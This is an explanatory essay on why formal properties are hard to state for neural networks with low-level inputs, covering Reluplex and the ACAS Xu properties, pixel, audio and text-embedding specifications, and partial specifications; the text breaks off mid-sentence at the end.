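# Why it is hard to state formal properties of deep networks that take pixels and other low-level inputs

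## What a property of a network is, and what a feature is

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove facts about how a neural network behaves, where ordinary engineering would only test it. A neural network is a program that is trained rather than written line by line. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the thousands or billions of numbers the program's behaviour depends on until it does well on a large collection of examples. These networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and help to steer vehicles. Where a mistake can kill someone, good test results give little assurance, because the next case may differ from every case tested. A proof that covers every case of some kind would therefore be very valuable.

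To prove a property of a network, someone must first write down exactly which inputs the property covers and what the network must output for them. This takes one line of school algebra for some networks, but it can be unclear how to begin when the inputs are photographs.

### Networks as functions

A network takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers, so mathematically it is a function, f. The calculation runs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that arrive from the layer before by its own weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked with a very common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative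 one by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If v is the list of activations from one layer, the next layer computes

ReLU(W·v + b)

where W holds the weights and b the biases. The whole network is one such step after another. Training sets W and b for every layer, and after that they stay put.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden units (units between input and output) and one output:

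ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always come to x₂, and the first adds whatever x₁ has in excess of it, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then prints a second network of the same shape with less friendly weights:

0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

It is much harder to see what the second network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to closely approximate the first. Real networks are far more like the second than the first, but they have many thousands of weights instead of nine.

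### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

Suppose someone wants to use the sloppy network to find the larger of two numbers between 0 and 10, and can live with an error of 0.1. That wish is a property, or specification: a precise statement that every input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. The general form is

if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y.

The precondition specifies the inputs (here, both numbers lie between 0 and 10), and the postcondition specifies what must be true of the outputs (the result is within 0.1 of the larger number). In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes them in braces before and after a call to the network, a notation borrowed from proofs about ordinary programs. The same form can express statements about two inputs, or two networks, at once. In every version, the property concerns only the inputs and outputs,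 not how the network computes one from the other.

The two results above satisfy the property, but for the inputs 10 and 0 the network returns 10.853, which is off by more than eight times the permitted error. This pair is a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. A single counterexample refutes the property. The counterexamples here form a thin region where the second number is very small compared with the first, covering about 4 percent of the square. Someone who tried twenty random pairs would miss this region nearly half the time and wrongly conclude that the property holds.

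A verifier is a program that, in principle, finds a violation of a property whenever one exists. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) describes translating the network and the property into one logical formula, then having a solver either prove that the property holds or produce a counterexample. The solver searches for an x that satisfies the precondition and whose output violates the postcondition. If it can show that no such x exists, the property holds for all of X, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody will ever try.

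The search is hard because of the ReLUs. Once each ReLU's sum is fixed as positive or negative, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs allows 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, a 91-digit number. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, postpones these choices. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, repairs the mismatch as the search goes on, and splits into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Often it had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs, because the bounds it had derived by then determined the rest. The problem is still NP-complete, so some networks will be too hard for any known method. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that Reluplex's proofs are not fully guaranteed, because the program used rounded arithmetic and their safeguards against rounding error cannot rule out mistakes.

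This procedure works the same way whatever the input numbers represent. *Reluplex* addressed networks that take a handful of measurements. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for convolutional networks, which scan an image patch by patch. The solver needs inequalities about the inputs, which somebody has to supply.

### A real property: the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known inequalities in the field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system designed for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, or a turn to the left or right that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Its designers first computed a table of hundreds of gigabytes that scores each of the five options in every situation it lists. Even a thinned-out version, with 120 million situations, took over two gigabytes, too much for certified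 aircraft hardware.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a single network to imitate the thinned-out table. The network had seven inputs and about 600,000 parameters, and it cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. However, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found that it took fifty times as long to run as the table. They describe the remedy, which was to use 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Since those two quantities select the network, each network needs only the remaining five as inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

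It was these 45 networks that Katz and colleagues verified, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. They wrote ten properties. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and coming closer, and its precondition reads as follows:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder's bearing, relative to the aircraft's own heading, is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead;
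- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own, is at least 3.10 radians, where a half-turn is about 3.14;
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second;
- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

In these networks the lowest score marks the best advice, so the postcondition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Stony Brook AI Institute's *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks* (2021), a set of seminar slides, defines a violation as a score for "clear of conflict" that is less than or equal to each of the other four. A counterexample would be five inputs within the limits above that produce such a score. Reluplex showed that no such inputs exist for any of the 42 networks. The three networks left out are for cases where no turn is in force and the aircraft are at least a minute from the same altitude, when "clear of conflict" may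 well be right. The 42 proofs took just under eight hours of computing in 2017.

Even an easy property like this one takes judgement to state. Angles in the system run from minus a half-turn to plus a half-turn, so an intruder whose relative heading is 3.12 radians satisfies the precondition, while its mirror image at −3.12 does not, although it is just as surely coming closer. The formula therefore covers fewer cases than the sentence it stands for. The property also rules out an absurd piece of advice without establishing that the aircraft will miss each other. Two aircraft that approach each other at a combined 1,940 feet per second or more will cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to make much difference. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found collisions when they simulated the networks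 and the moving aircraft together.

The full set of ten, with what Reluplex made of them:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
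| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, coming closer | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advice | Proved for all 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advice | Proved for all 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved (1 network) |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Proved (1 network) |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer in time (1 network) |
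| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Counterexample (1 network) |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Proved (1 network) |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Proved (1 network) |

When a property fails, the fault may lie in the network or in the property. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already suggested the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues concluded that the network needed retraining. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team decided that the networks were fine. They are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so they may tell an aircraft that is already turning to turn further even when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong, or at least stricter than necessary.

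So writing properties took expertise and some trial and error even here. Albarghouthi also says that thinking of these ten properties takes someone who knows collision avoidance, and that even an expert may overlook cases. He counts himself among the researchers who consider specification harder than verification. Still, once the expert had a requirement, writing it in symbols was almost routine. "Straight ahead" became a limit on one number, and "coming closer" became a limit on another. This worked because every input to an ACAS Xu network is high-level, meaning that each number on its own represents something people care about and measure in familiar units.

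### Features, designed and learned

Other software computed the distance, bearing and speed from raw sensor measurements before they reached the network. These quantities are examples of features. A feature is anything computed from the input that is useful for the task. For most of the history of computer vision, people designed features by hand, which is called feature engineering.

A program that detects pedestrians in small pictures receives each picture as pixels. A pixel value is a low-level input because it gives only the brightness of one dot, which means almost nothing on its own. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published a method that became standard. For a picture 64 pixels wide and 128 high, their program first compares neighbouring pixels to find where brightness changes sharply, and in which direction. It then divides the picture into squares of eight by eight pixels and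 records how much edge each square contains in each of nine directions. Finally, it evens out the contrast between neighbouring squares, which produces a list of 3,780 numbers. The only learned part is a simple classifier, trained on examples, that uses these numbers to decide whether the picture shows a pedestrian. Dalal and Triggs had decided in advance that edges and their directions captured what mattered about a person's outline, and that most colour and fine texture could be discarded.

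In feature learning, training determines which features the network computes. The network receives pixels, or something very close to them, and its early layers compute features using weights that training has adjusted only to reduce mistakes at the final task. The turning point came in 2012 at ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network. With five guesses allowed per photograph, it missed the right category 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. Within a few years, nearly every serious entrant used a deep network.

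The main reason for the change was accuracy. Any information that a hand-designed feature discards is lost before learning starts, and more data cannot recover it. A designer's good guess is useful when there are few examples, but with a million examples and processors fast enough to use them, training finds better features than the designer did. Learning the features also saved labour, because someone who wanted to recognise tumours instead of pedestrians could train much the same network on different pictures, where previously the new task might have required months of design.

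A learned feature stands for whatever helped during training, and there may be no word for it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prove things about the network. Dalal and Triggs, by contrast, could have said what each of their 3,780 numbers stood for, such as the amount of near-vertical edge in a certain square. Properties are also hard to state in terms of pixels. For example, a car might be required to brake when there is a pedestrian in the road ahead. If the network's inputs include the distance to the nearest pedestrian, the precondition is a single inequality, like those for ACAS Xu. If the inputs are the pixels of a camera image, the precondition has to use conditions on brightness values to pick out all the images that show a pedestrian in the road.

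In February 2018, Lindsey Kuper, a computer scientist then at Intel Labs who was collaborating with the Reluplex team, pointed out that the ACAS Xu networks have fairly high-level inputs, which makes it relatively easy at least to state what one wants to prove. She said this may be a lot harder for a network that starts from something like pixels. She thought this should give people pause, since the whole point of deep learning is that one can start with low-level inputs and let the computer find out which features are important. She added that the ACAS Xu networks are called "deep" mostly because of their number of layers. If that is right, the proofs about them are good evidence that a verifier can handle several layers of ReLUs, but little evidence about whether anyone can write a useful property for a network that takes pixels. Kuper did know of one kind of property that can be stated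 for any network, robustness to small changes in the input, though she had called such properties "kind of boring".

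## What makes an input hard to write conditions on

Kuper worried about low-level inputs such as pixels. But a camera image also contains far more numbers than the five that an ACAS Xu network receives, and people may disagree about whether it shows, say, a pedestrian. A condition can therefore be hard to write because the numbers mean little alone, because there are many of them, or because the concept is vague. These problems often occur together, and researchers often mention them together. In *CAMUS*, for instance, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) say that ACAS Xu was an easier case because it had few inputs and their meaning was stated. Testing each cause alone shows how much it contributes.

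### Many numbers

Suppose that a requirement applies only in daylight, and that "daylight" means an average brightness of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a camera with a million pixels, the precondition is

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ ≥ 500,000

A bound on an image's average brightness is a single linear inequality, the kind of condition that verifiers handle best. It is easy to write even though the input is very large and low-level, because the average does not depend on where the bright pixels are.

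Examples from an annual contest between verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), support this. One group of networks predicts how to run a power grid from the electrical loads on it, and has up to 402 inputs. The properties are engineering requirements that voltages, generator outputs and the flow along each line stay within limits, and that the power at each node balance. Another network classifies photographs from 150,528 input values. Some of its properties allow all of those values to change a little and require the classification to stay the same. This requirement, called local robustness, can be stated without describing what the photograph shows.

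Large inputs do make properties long. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robustness property for an image network with 792 inputs. The property takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the contest's standard format, which at the time could not refer to a whole image at once. The paper also describes two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which a person writes the short version and a program produces the long one. Large inputs can also slow down the verifier, but that happens after someone has stated the property.

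### Vague concepts

"A fair credit decision" is the opposite case, because the input is easy to describe and all the difficulty is in defining "fair". A bank's network might receive twenty named values, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job.

One person may mean by fairness that changing only the applicant's sex must never change the decision. This is easy to write as a property of two inputs that agree in the other nineteen columns. Someone else may mean that the bank should approve the same share of men as of women. That requirement concerns proportions in a population, so it does not fit the form "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y". Others care most about whether the network makes mistakes equally often for both groups. The bank cannot simply adopt every definition. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that three common fairness conditions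 for risk scores cannot all hold at once, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

The bank, a regulator or a court has to choose a meaning, because better sensors or a better specification language would not settle it. Once one of them has chosen, the formula may be short.

### Numbers that mean little alone

To test low-level inputs alone, the input has to be small and the concept exact. The following example is invented for that purpose.

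A network that takes a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 inputs, fewer than the largest of the power-grid networks. It might be required to answer "bar" whenever the image contains a dark upright bar, one to three pixels wide, running from top to bottom on a light background, where "dark" means a brightness of at most 0.3 and "light" means at least 0.7. This requirement is precise, but no single pixel shows whether there is a bar, because a dark pixel could also belong to a smudge.

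The precondition can require the image to fit at least one of a set of templates, with one template for each width and position of the bar. If the bar is one pixel wide and stands in column 5, the 16 pixels of that column must be dark and the other 240 must be light, which takes 256 inequalities. A bar one pixel wide has 16 possible positions, a bar two pixels wide has 15, and a bar three pixels wide has 14, which makes 45 templates and 11,520 inequalities. The competition's format allows lists of alternatives like this.

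The list cannot have fewer than 45 groups of linear inequalities. If two images satisfy the same group, so does their pixel-by-pixel average. This causes no trouble for the ACAS Xu inputs, because a bearing halfway between two that count as straight ahead also counts as straight ahead. But averaging an image that has a bar in column 5 with one that has a bar in column 9 produces two grey columns and no dark bar. For any two of the 45 templates, some pixel must be dark in one and light in the other, and the average of its two values falls between 0.35 and 0.65. A group that covered images from two templates would therefore also admit images that fail the definition, so each template needs its own group.

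If the bar can also tilt and stop short of the edges, about 20 tilts and 10 lengths give about 9,000 templates and 2.3 million inequalities. This is an undercount, because it allows each length only one vertical position. A short program could still write out all the inequalities. If the verifier took 116 seconds per template, the limit that Ladner and colleagues set for each ACAS Xu property, checking all the templates would take twelve days on one machine.

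But a slightly curved bar fits none of the 9,000 templates, so the proof does not cover it, even though anyone would call it a bar. The author could add templates for curved bars, then for bars with a chip missing, then for bars in shadow. Better inequalities help with some of these cases. For shadow, the author can require each pixel of the bar to be at least 0.3 darker than the background beside it, instead of darker than a fixed level. For a cluttered background, the author might drop the requirement that all the other pixels be light, but then a completely black image fits every template. Each repair handles one kind of variation that somebody has thought of, and there is no test for whether the list of variations is complete.

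The example also shows that whether an input is "low-level" depends on the concept in question. Pixels are good inputs for a property about average brightness, or about a single pixel stuck at white. They are bad inputs for a property about bars, because moving a one-pixel-wide bar sideways by one column changes 32 of the 256 numbers but leaves the concept unchanged.

### Pedestrians and the semantic gap

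Defining "pedestrian" in terms of the pixels of a camera image runs into all three problems. In *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, a report from a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) list some of the variation a condition would have to allow for: the person's distance and orientation, objects that hide part of the body, and natural differences in shape and pose. Girard-Satabin and colleagues add the weather, the light and the camera angle. They conclude that no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists, and that a handmade one would be tedious to build and still incomplete.

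Very little on these lists is vague. Someone seen from behind in the rain is clearly a pedestrian. Some cases are disputable, such as a person pushing a bicycle or climbing out of a car, but a rule can settle many of them. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street images, has one label for people on foot and another for people riding something. Such a rule makes the word "pedestrian" more exact, but it doesn't help anyone state a condition on pixels. Most of the difficulty with pedestrians is the same as the difficulty with bars, but on a far larger scale.

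Devanbu and colleagues accept that a complete specification of such a network is out of reach. They recommend partial specifications, which state some of what must be true of a correct network. One example is a limit on how sharply a network may steer. The 9,000 bar templates would be another, since a proof about them is a valid result about 9,000 kinds of image, though not about bars in general.

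People who built image search engines met this problem long before anyone tried to verify a deep network. In the 1990s, their programs compared pictures by colour, texture and simple shapes, but users wanted pictures of beaches or of a particular politician. In 2000, Arnold Smeulders, Marcel Worring and colleagues reviewed some 200 publications on image search in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*. They used the term "semantic gap", which became standard, for the difference between the information a program can extract from an image and the meaning the image has for a particular user in a particular situation. They distinguished it from the "sensory gap" between an object in the world and a recording of it, which arises because viewpoint, lighting and objects in the way affect what the camera records. Much of what Devanbu and colleagues list for pedestrians belongs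 to the sensory gap.

Smeulders and colleagues also observed that the difficulty depends on how varied the images are. In a narrow domain, such as portraits taken from the front against a plain background, the images vary in limited and predictable ways that a designer can exploit. The bar images are a very narrow domain, while street scenes are a broad one. A search engine can also be useful despite a fairly wide gap, because the user looks through the results and ignores the bad ones. A precondition has no user to correct it, and it has to include or exclude every possible image before the proof begins.

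### Sound

A recording of speech is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second, and each number gives the air pressure at one instant. One sample means as little as one pixel, and researchers have written conditions on samples in much the same way as on pixels. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, verified networks that recognise short spoken commands. For a recording of someone saying "stop", the precondition puts an interval around every sample:

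sᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ sᵢ + ε

Ryou and colleagues express the permitted change in decibels relative to the loudest sample, so −60 decibels would let each sample change by up to a thousandth of the loudest one. The condition covers faint noise added to one recording of "stop", but not another person saying the word or the same person saying it more slowly, although they mention changes of voice among the variations such a network has to handle.

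Ryou and colleagues' networks received the output of a conventional program, which cut the recording into short frames and calculated the energy in each frequency band of each frame, on a logarithmic scale. Each number has a plain description, like the edge measurements of Dalal and Triggs, but the numbers make "stop" little easier to define, because the word is a pattern across many frames and bands, and different speakers produce it differently. Inputs that people can name help only if they are close to the concept in the requirement. Ryou and colleagues stated their condition on the raw samples and used the verifier to trace it through the energy calculation.

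Other work on sound has used the same kind of condition. *Reluplex*-style proofs need a number for the permitted change. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), which studied networks that identify speakers by voice, used a limit of 0.01 that "was selected arbitrarily". *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) studied networks that tell white, pink and brown noise apart. These three have textbook definitions, based on how quickly power falls as frequency rises, so they are defined much more exactly than "stop". The properties were still about changes to 300 given recordings, perhaps partly because the definitions describe noise on average and a short recording matches them only roughly.

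### Text and the embedding gap

A word, unlike a pixel, means something by itself, so a simple search can check whether a message contains "refund". But requirements are usually about what a whole sentence means. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. The user could ask "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", which share only the word "a".

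Verifiers add a further difficulty because they work with ranges of numbers, not words, so another trained program first converts each sentence into an embedding. This is a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings should end up close together. Casadio and colleagues used lists of 30 numbers, none of which has a name. The verifier checks a region of this 30-dimensional space. But most points in the space are not the embedding of any sentence, and no function maps a point back to a sentence, so people cannot easily tell what a region contains. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

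They measured its effect on two small networks, one that recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot and one that recognises medical queries. They put a cube around the embedding of each relevant training sentence and used a verifier to try to prove that the network classifies every point in the cube correctly. Then they generated altered versions of the sentences, mostly with misspellings or with missing, repeated or rearranged words, and counted how many fell inside the cubes. They also tried one large box around all the relevant sentences, trimmed to exclude the others.

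| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes reaching 0.005 each way | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes reaching 0.05 each way | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One trimmed box | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

For medical queries, the verifier succeeded on nearly 98 percent of the smallest cubes, but these cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences, so the proofs, though correct, cover almost nothing that a user might type. Larger regions contain many more of the sentences, but the verifier succeeds on hardly any of those regions.

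Casadio and colleagues got better results on both counts by fitting each box around a sentence together with its altered versions. The 2026 competition includes 1,080 properties built this way. But a box can still contain sentences whose meaning has changed. When the researchers asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one of its versions was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a box includes that sentence, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

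*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses finite lists of edits instead of regions. For each text, someone supplies one list of edits that keep the meaning and another of edits that change it, for example by adding a "not" or altering a quantity. The certificate establishes that every edit on the first list moves the embedding less than any edit on the second does. This avoids the meaningless points, since everything on the lists is real text. But the guarantee covers only the listed edits, and a person or another program has to decide which edits keep the meaning.

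Casadio and colleagues point out that every point in the space of pixel values corresponds to a valid image. A person can therefore display a counterexample made of pixels and see whether it is a street or meaningless static, which is impossible with text when a point corresponds to no sentence. Girard-Satabin and colleagues agree that every point is technically an image, but add that few of these images make sense and that nobody can describe which ones. There is no formula for "images that a car's camera might really record", and Cordeiro and colleagues say the same of most kinds of input. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

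More recent work uses "embedding gap" more broadly. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use it for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about quantities people understand with proofs about the unitless numbers inside a network. In their example, a network keeps a car on a road 6 metres wide, using two sensor readings of its distance from the centre line. The safety property covers readings of up to 3.25 metres on either side, but the software adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8 before the network receives it, so the network's inputs range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. With the Vehicle language, an engineer can write 3.25 and leave the conversion to the program. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a less tidy case. If software codes the answers "yes" and "no" as 0 and 1, people usually give the verifier the whole range between them to save time, and it may then return a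 counterexample of 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

Software can close the gap in the car example because the conversion is one line of arithmetic, but there is no such conversion for sentences. Vehicle's approach doesn't solve the problem with pedestrians either, because Daggitt and colleagues count images among the things that people can already interpret. Their method converts scaled numbers back to ordinary pixel values, but the semantic gap lies between those pixel values and the pedestrian.

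### From a sentence to a formula

Even when every quantity has a name, someone still has to turn the requirement into a formula that means the same thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies relevant to specifying and checking what agents do, where an agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, and identifies specification as the bottleneck. Its main evidence comes from a benchmark called Planetarium, in which a language model reads a description of a planning problem and rewrites it in PDDL, a formal language for such problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its answers described the right problem. The best model given extra training for the task reached 34.2 percent. A verifier that receives one of the wrong formulas may correctly report that it holds, giving false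 assurance about the intended requirement.

These percentages come from a single benchmark, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would score. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty. The kind of error is still informative. Every problem in the benchmark has a reference answer and is stated in plain language instead of pixels, so vagueness and low-level input are unlikely explanations. The models wrote formulas that looked right but meant something else, which is a risk for any pipeline that turns plain language into verifier queries. People make such mistakes too. For example, the third ACAS Xu property leaves out the mirror-image angles.

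## The argument that a statable property would make learning unnecessary

Nobody has written a complete condition on pixels for "pedestrian", and Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason to think that nobody could. Their example is a network that drives a car and has to slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. Stating this property in terms of pixels would require specifying the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign. If anyone could do that, they write, "machine learning would not be necessary in the first place", because a programmer could build a detector straight from the specification.

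Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A property about images that show a stop sign needs a condition on pixels that holds for exactly those images.
2. Such a condition is itself a recogniser of stop signs.
3. People train networks to recognise stop signs because nobody can write such a recogniser.

By this argument, people cannot state the property in the cases where they need learning. If the argument is sound, better tools would not resolve Kuper's worry about low-level inputs, because nobody could state the most useful properties of networks that learn their own features.

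### Who holds the argument

Xie and colleagues are unusual in saying that a specification would make learning unnecessary. They use this point to motivate a workaround, in which a second trained network decides whether the image shows a stop sign. Other researchers agree with parts of the argument, most widely that nobody can write the recogniser.

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote that image classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense", since the ideal is to label each image as a person would. They represent human perception as a function f from images to labels. Training approximates f from a finite number of labelled examples, but nobody has a formula for f.

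Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry were more cautious in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first version 2016). They wrote that specifying a learned component is hard, and "perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues called specifying any task that mimics human perception "very hard, if not impossible". Both papers recommend specifying the whole system instead.

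*Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) says it is impossible to specify, in a form that verifiers can analyse, that a classifier handles pedestrians correctly. It then proves a property of a different network for all the images that a generator produces. Kaestner's slides for a university course, *Model Quality 1*, say that engineers use machine learning "precisely because we do not have a specification".

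None of these authors offers a proof of impossibility. They appeal to examples, and to the fact that nobody has managed it.

### Properties that need no exact condition

Suppose an engineer uses some condition C in place of "shows a stop sign", and a verifier proves that the network brakes whenever C holds. If C is too narrow, the proof is still valid but covers fewer images, like the proofs about the bar templates. If C is too wide, the property covers every stop sign but also requires braking for some images without one, so a good network would fail it. A wider condition is harmless when the requirement also suits the extra images. For example, a rule against sudden acceleration near stop signs could reasonably apply to any image with a large red patch.

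Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, develop this idea for car makers. They call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input, and partial if it sometimes leaves a choice. The usefulness of a partial specification, in their view, is that it still constrains a potentially infinite set of inputs, which no collection of examples does. They list several kinds, most of them with pedestrian examples:

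| Kind of constraint | Example | Does someone have to define "pedestrian", or something like it, in pixels? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is a pedestrian | Yes, by defining the body parts |
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall | In part: someone must define the object and how to get its real height |
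| Invariance | Moving the picture one pixel to the right does not change the answer | No |
| Context | A pedestrian is near the road and not in a shop window, where it may be a mannequin | Yes, and the road and the window as well |
| Probability | The heights of pedestrians follow a known distribution | Yes, to measure the heights, and the constraint applies only to large collections |

The sufficient condition leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden, which is acceptable in a partial specification. More seriously, it is not yet a condition on pixels. Salay and Czarnecki write it as a logical formula with terms such as Leg(l) and Torso(t), then point out that "leg" and "torso" are as hard to specify as "pedestrian". They call this the grounding problem. A verifier therefore could not evaluate the formula on an image. Allowing the condition to be inexact does not by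 itself answer Xie and colleagues, because even an inexact condition on legs requires a way to recognise legs.

Invariance does escape, because it compares the network's answers to two images without saying what either of them shows. Even so, the example needs care. Salay and Czarnecki define an invariance as

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

where F is the classifier and g is the change, in this case a shift of one pixel to the right. Suppose that g fills the empty column on the left with black. If g is applied as many times as the image has columns, any image turns completely black. The answer is not allowed to change at any step, so F must give every image the answer that it gives to a black one. The only classifiers with this property are one that always says yes and one that always says no.

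An engineer can repair the property by requiring the same answer only for shifts of up to five pixels from each of a thousand chosen photographs. This version is sensible and needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it covers only those photographs and their shifted copies. The engineer could instead restrict the property to images in which any pedestrian stays well inside the frame. That would cover far more images, but it would require the definition of a pedestrian that the property was supposed to avoid.

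Sometimes a broader concept is enough. To avoid hitting people, a car needs to detect that something is in the way, and it matters less whether it is a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki therefore suggest running a conventional program alongside the trained network to separate objects from non-objects, and relying on that program for safety. This is plausible for a sensor that measures distances, because "something solid within 20 metres" is then close to an inequality on its readings. With a single camera, however, "object" is hardly easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

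ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, recommends many methods for checking software. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of these would still apply to a component with no specification, giving more weight to the methods that the standard recommends more strongly. They found that 50 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods would apply, even assuming that engineers can read and understand the component's inner workings. They propose changing the standard to call for the strongest partial specification available, meaning the one that leaves the least to learning, together with requirements on the data.

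The premise that a property needs an exact condition is therefore false in general. It does hold for the property Xie and colleagues have in mind, which should apply to every image of a stop sign and to no others.

### Stating a condition and deciding whether it holds

An exact condition is trivially a recogniser, in the sense that it divides all images into those that satisfy it and those that do not. But Xie and colleagues' conclusion that learning would be unnecessary follows only if a programmer can turn the condition into a program that gives its answer before the car reaches the sign.

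A property can be easy to state without providing a method for satisfying it. For example, the complete specification for sorting a list of numbers is that the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. Seshia and colleagues mention networks that learn to sort, and note that the usual specifications for ordinary programs apply to them too. The most literal program based on this specification would try one rearrangement after another until it found an ordered one. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion per second this could take 77 years. Good sorting methods need fewer than a hundred comparisons for the same list, but somebody still had to invent them after the specification was stated.

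The comparison is imperfect, because the specification of sorting relates an output to an input, whereas the stop sign property needs a condition on the input alone. But a condition on the input can also be short to state but hard to decide, such as "this map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match". A finished colouring is quick to check, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, like the problem that Reluplex solves, and no known method is fast on every large map.

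The condition on maps has the form "there is a colouring such that...". For vision, a condition of the same form would be "there is a scene that would produce this image". Seshia and colleagues provide the notation. Let s describe a scene, including the cars, the people, the road and the light, and let R be a rendering procedure that turns the description into an image, so that R(s) = x. Then "x shows a pedestrian" becomes

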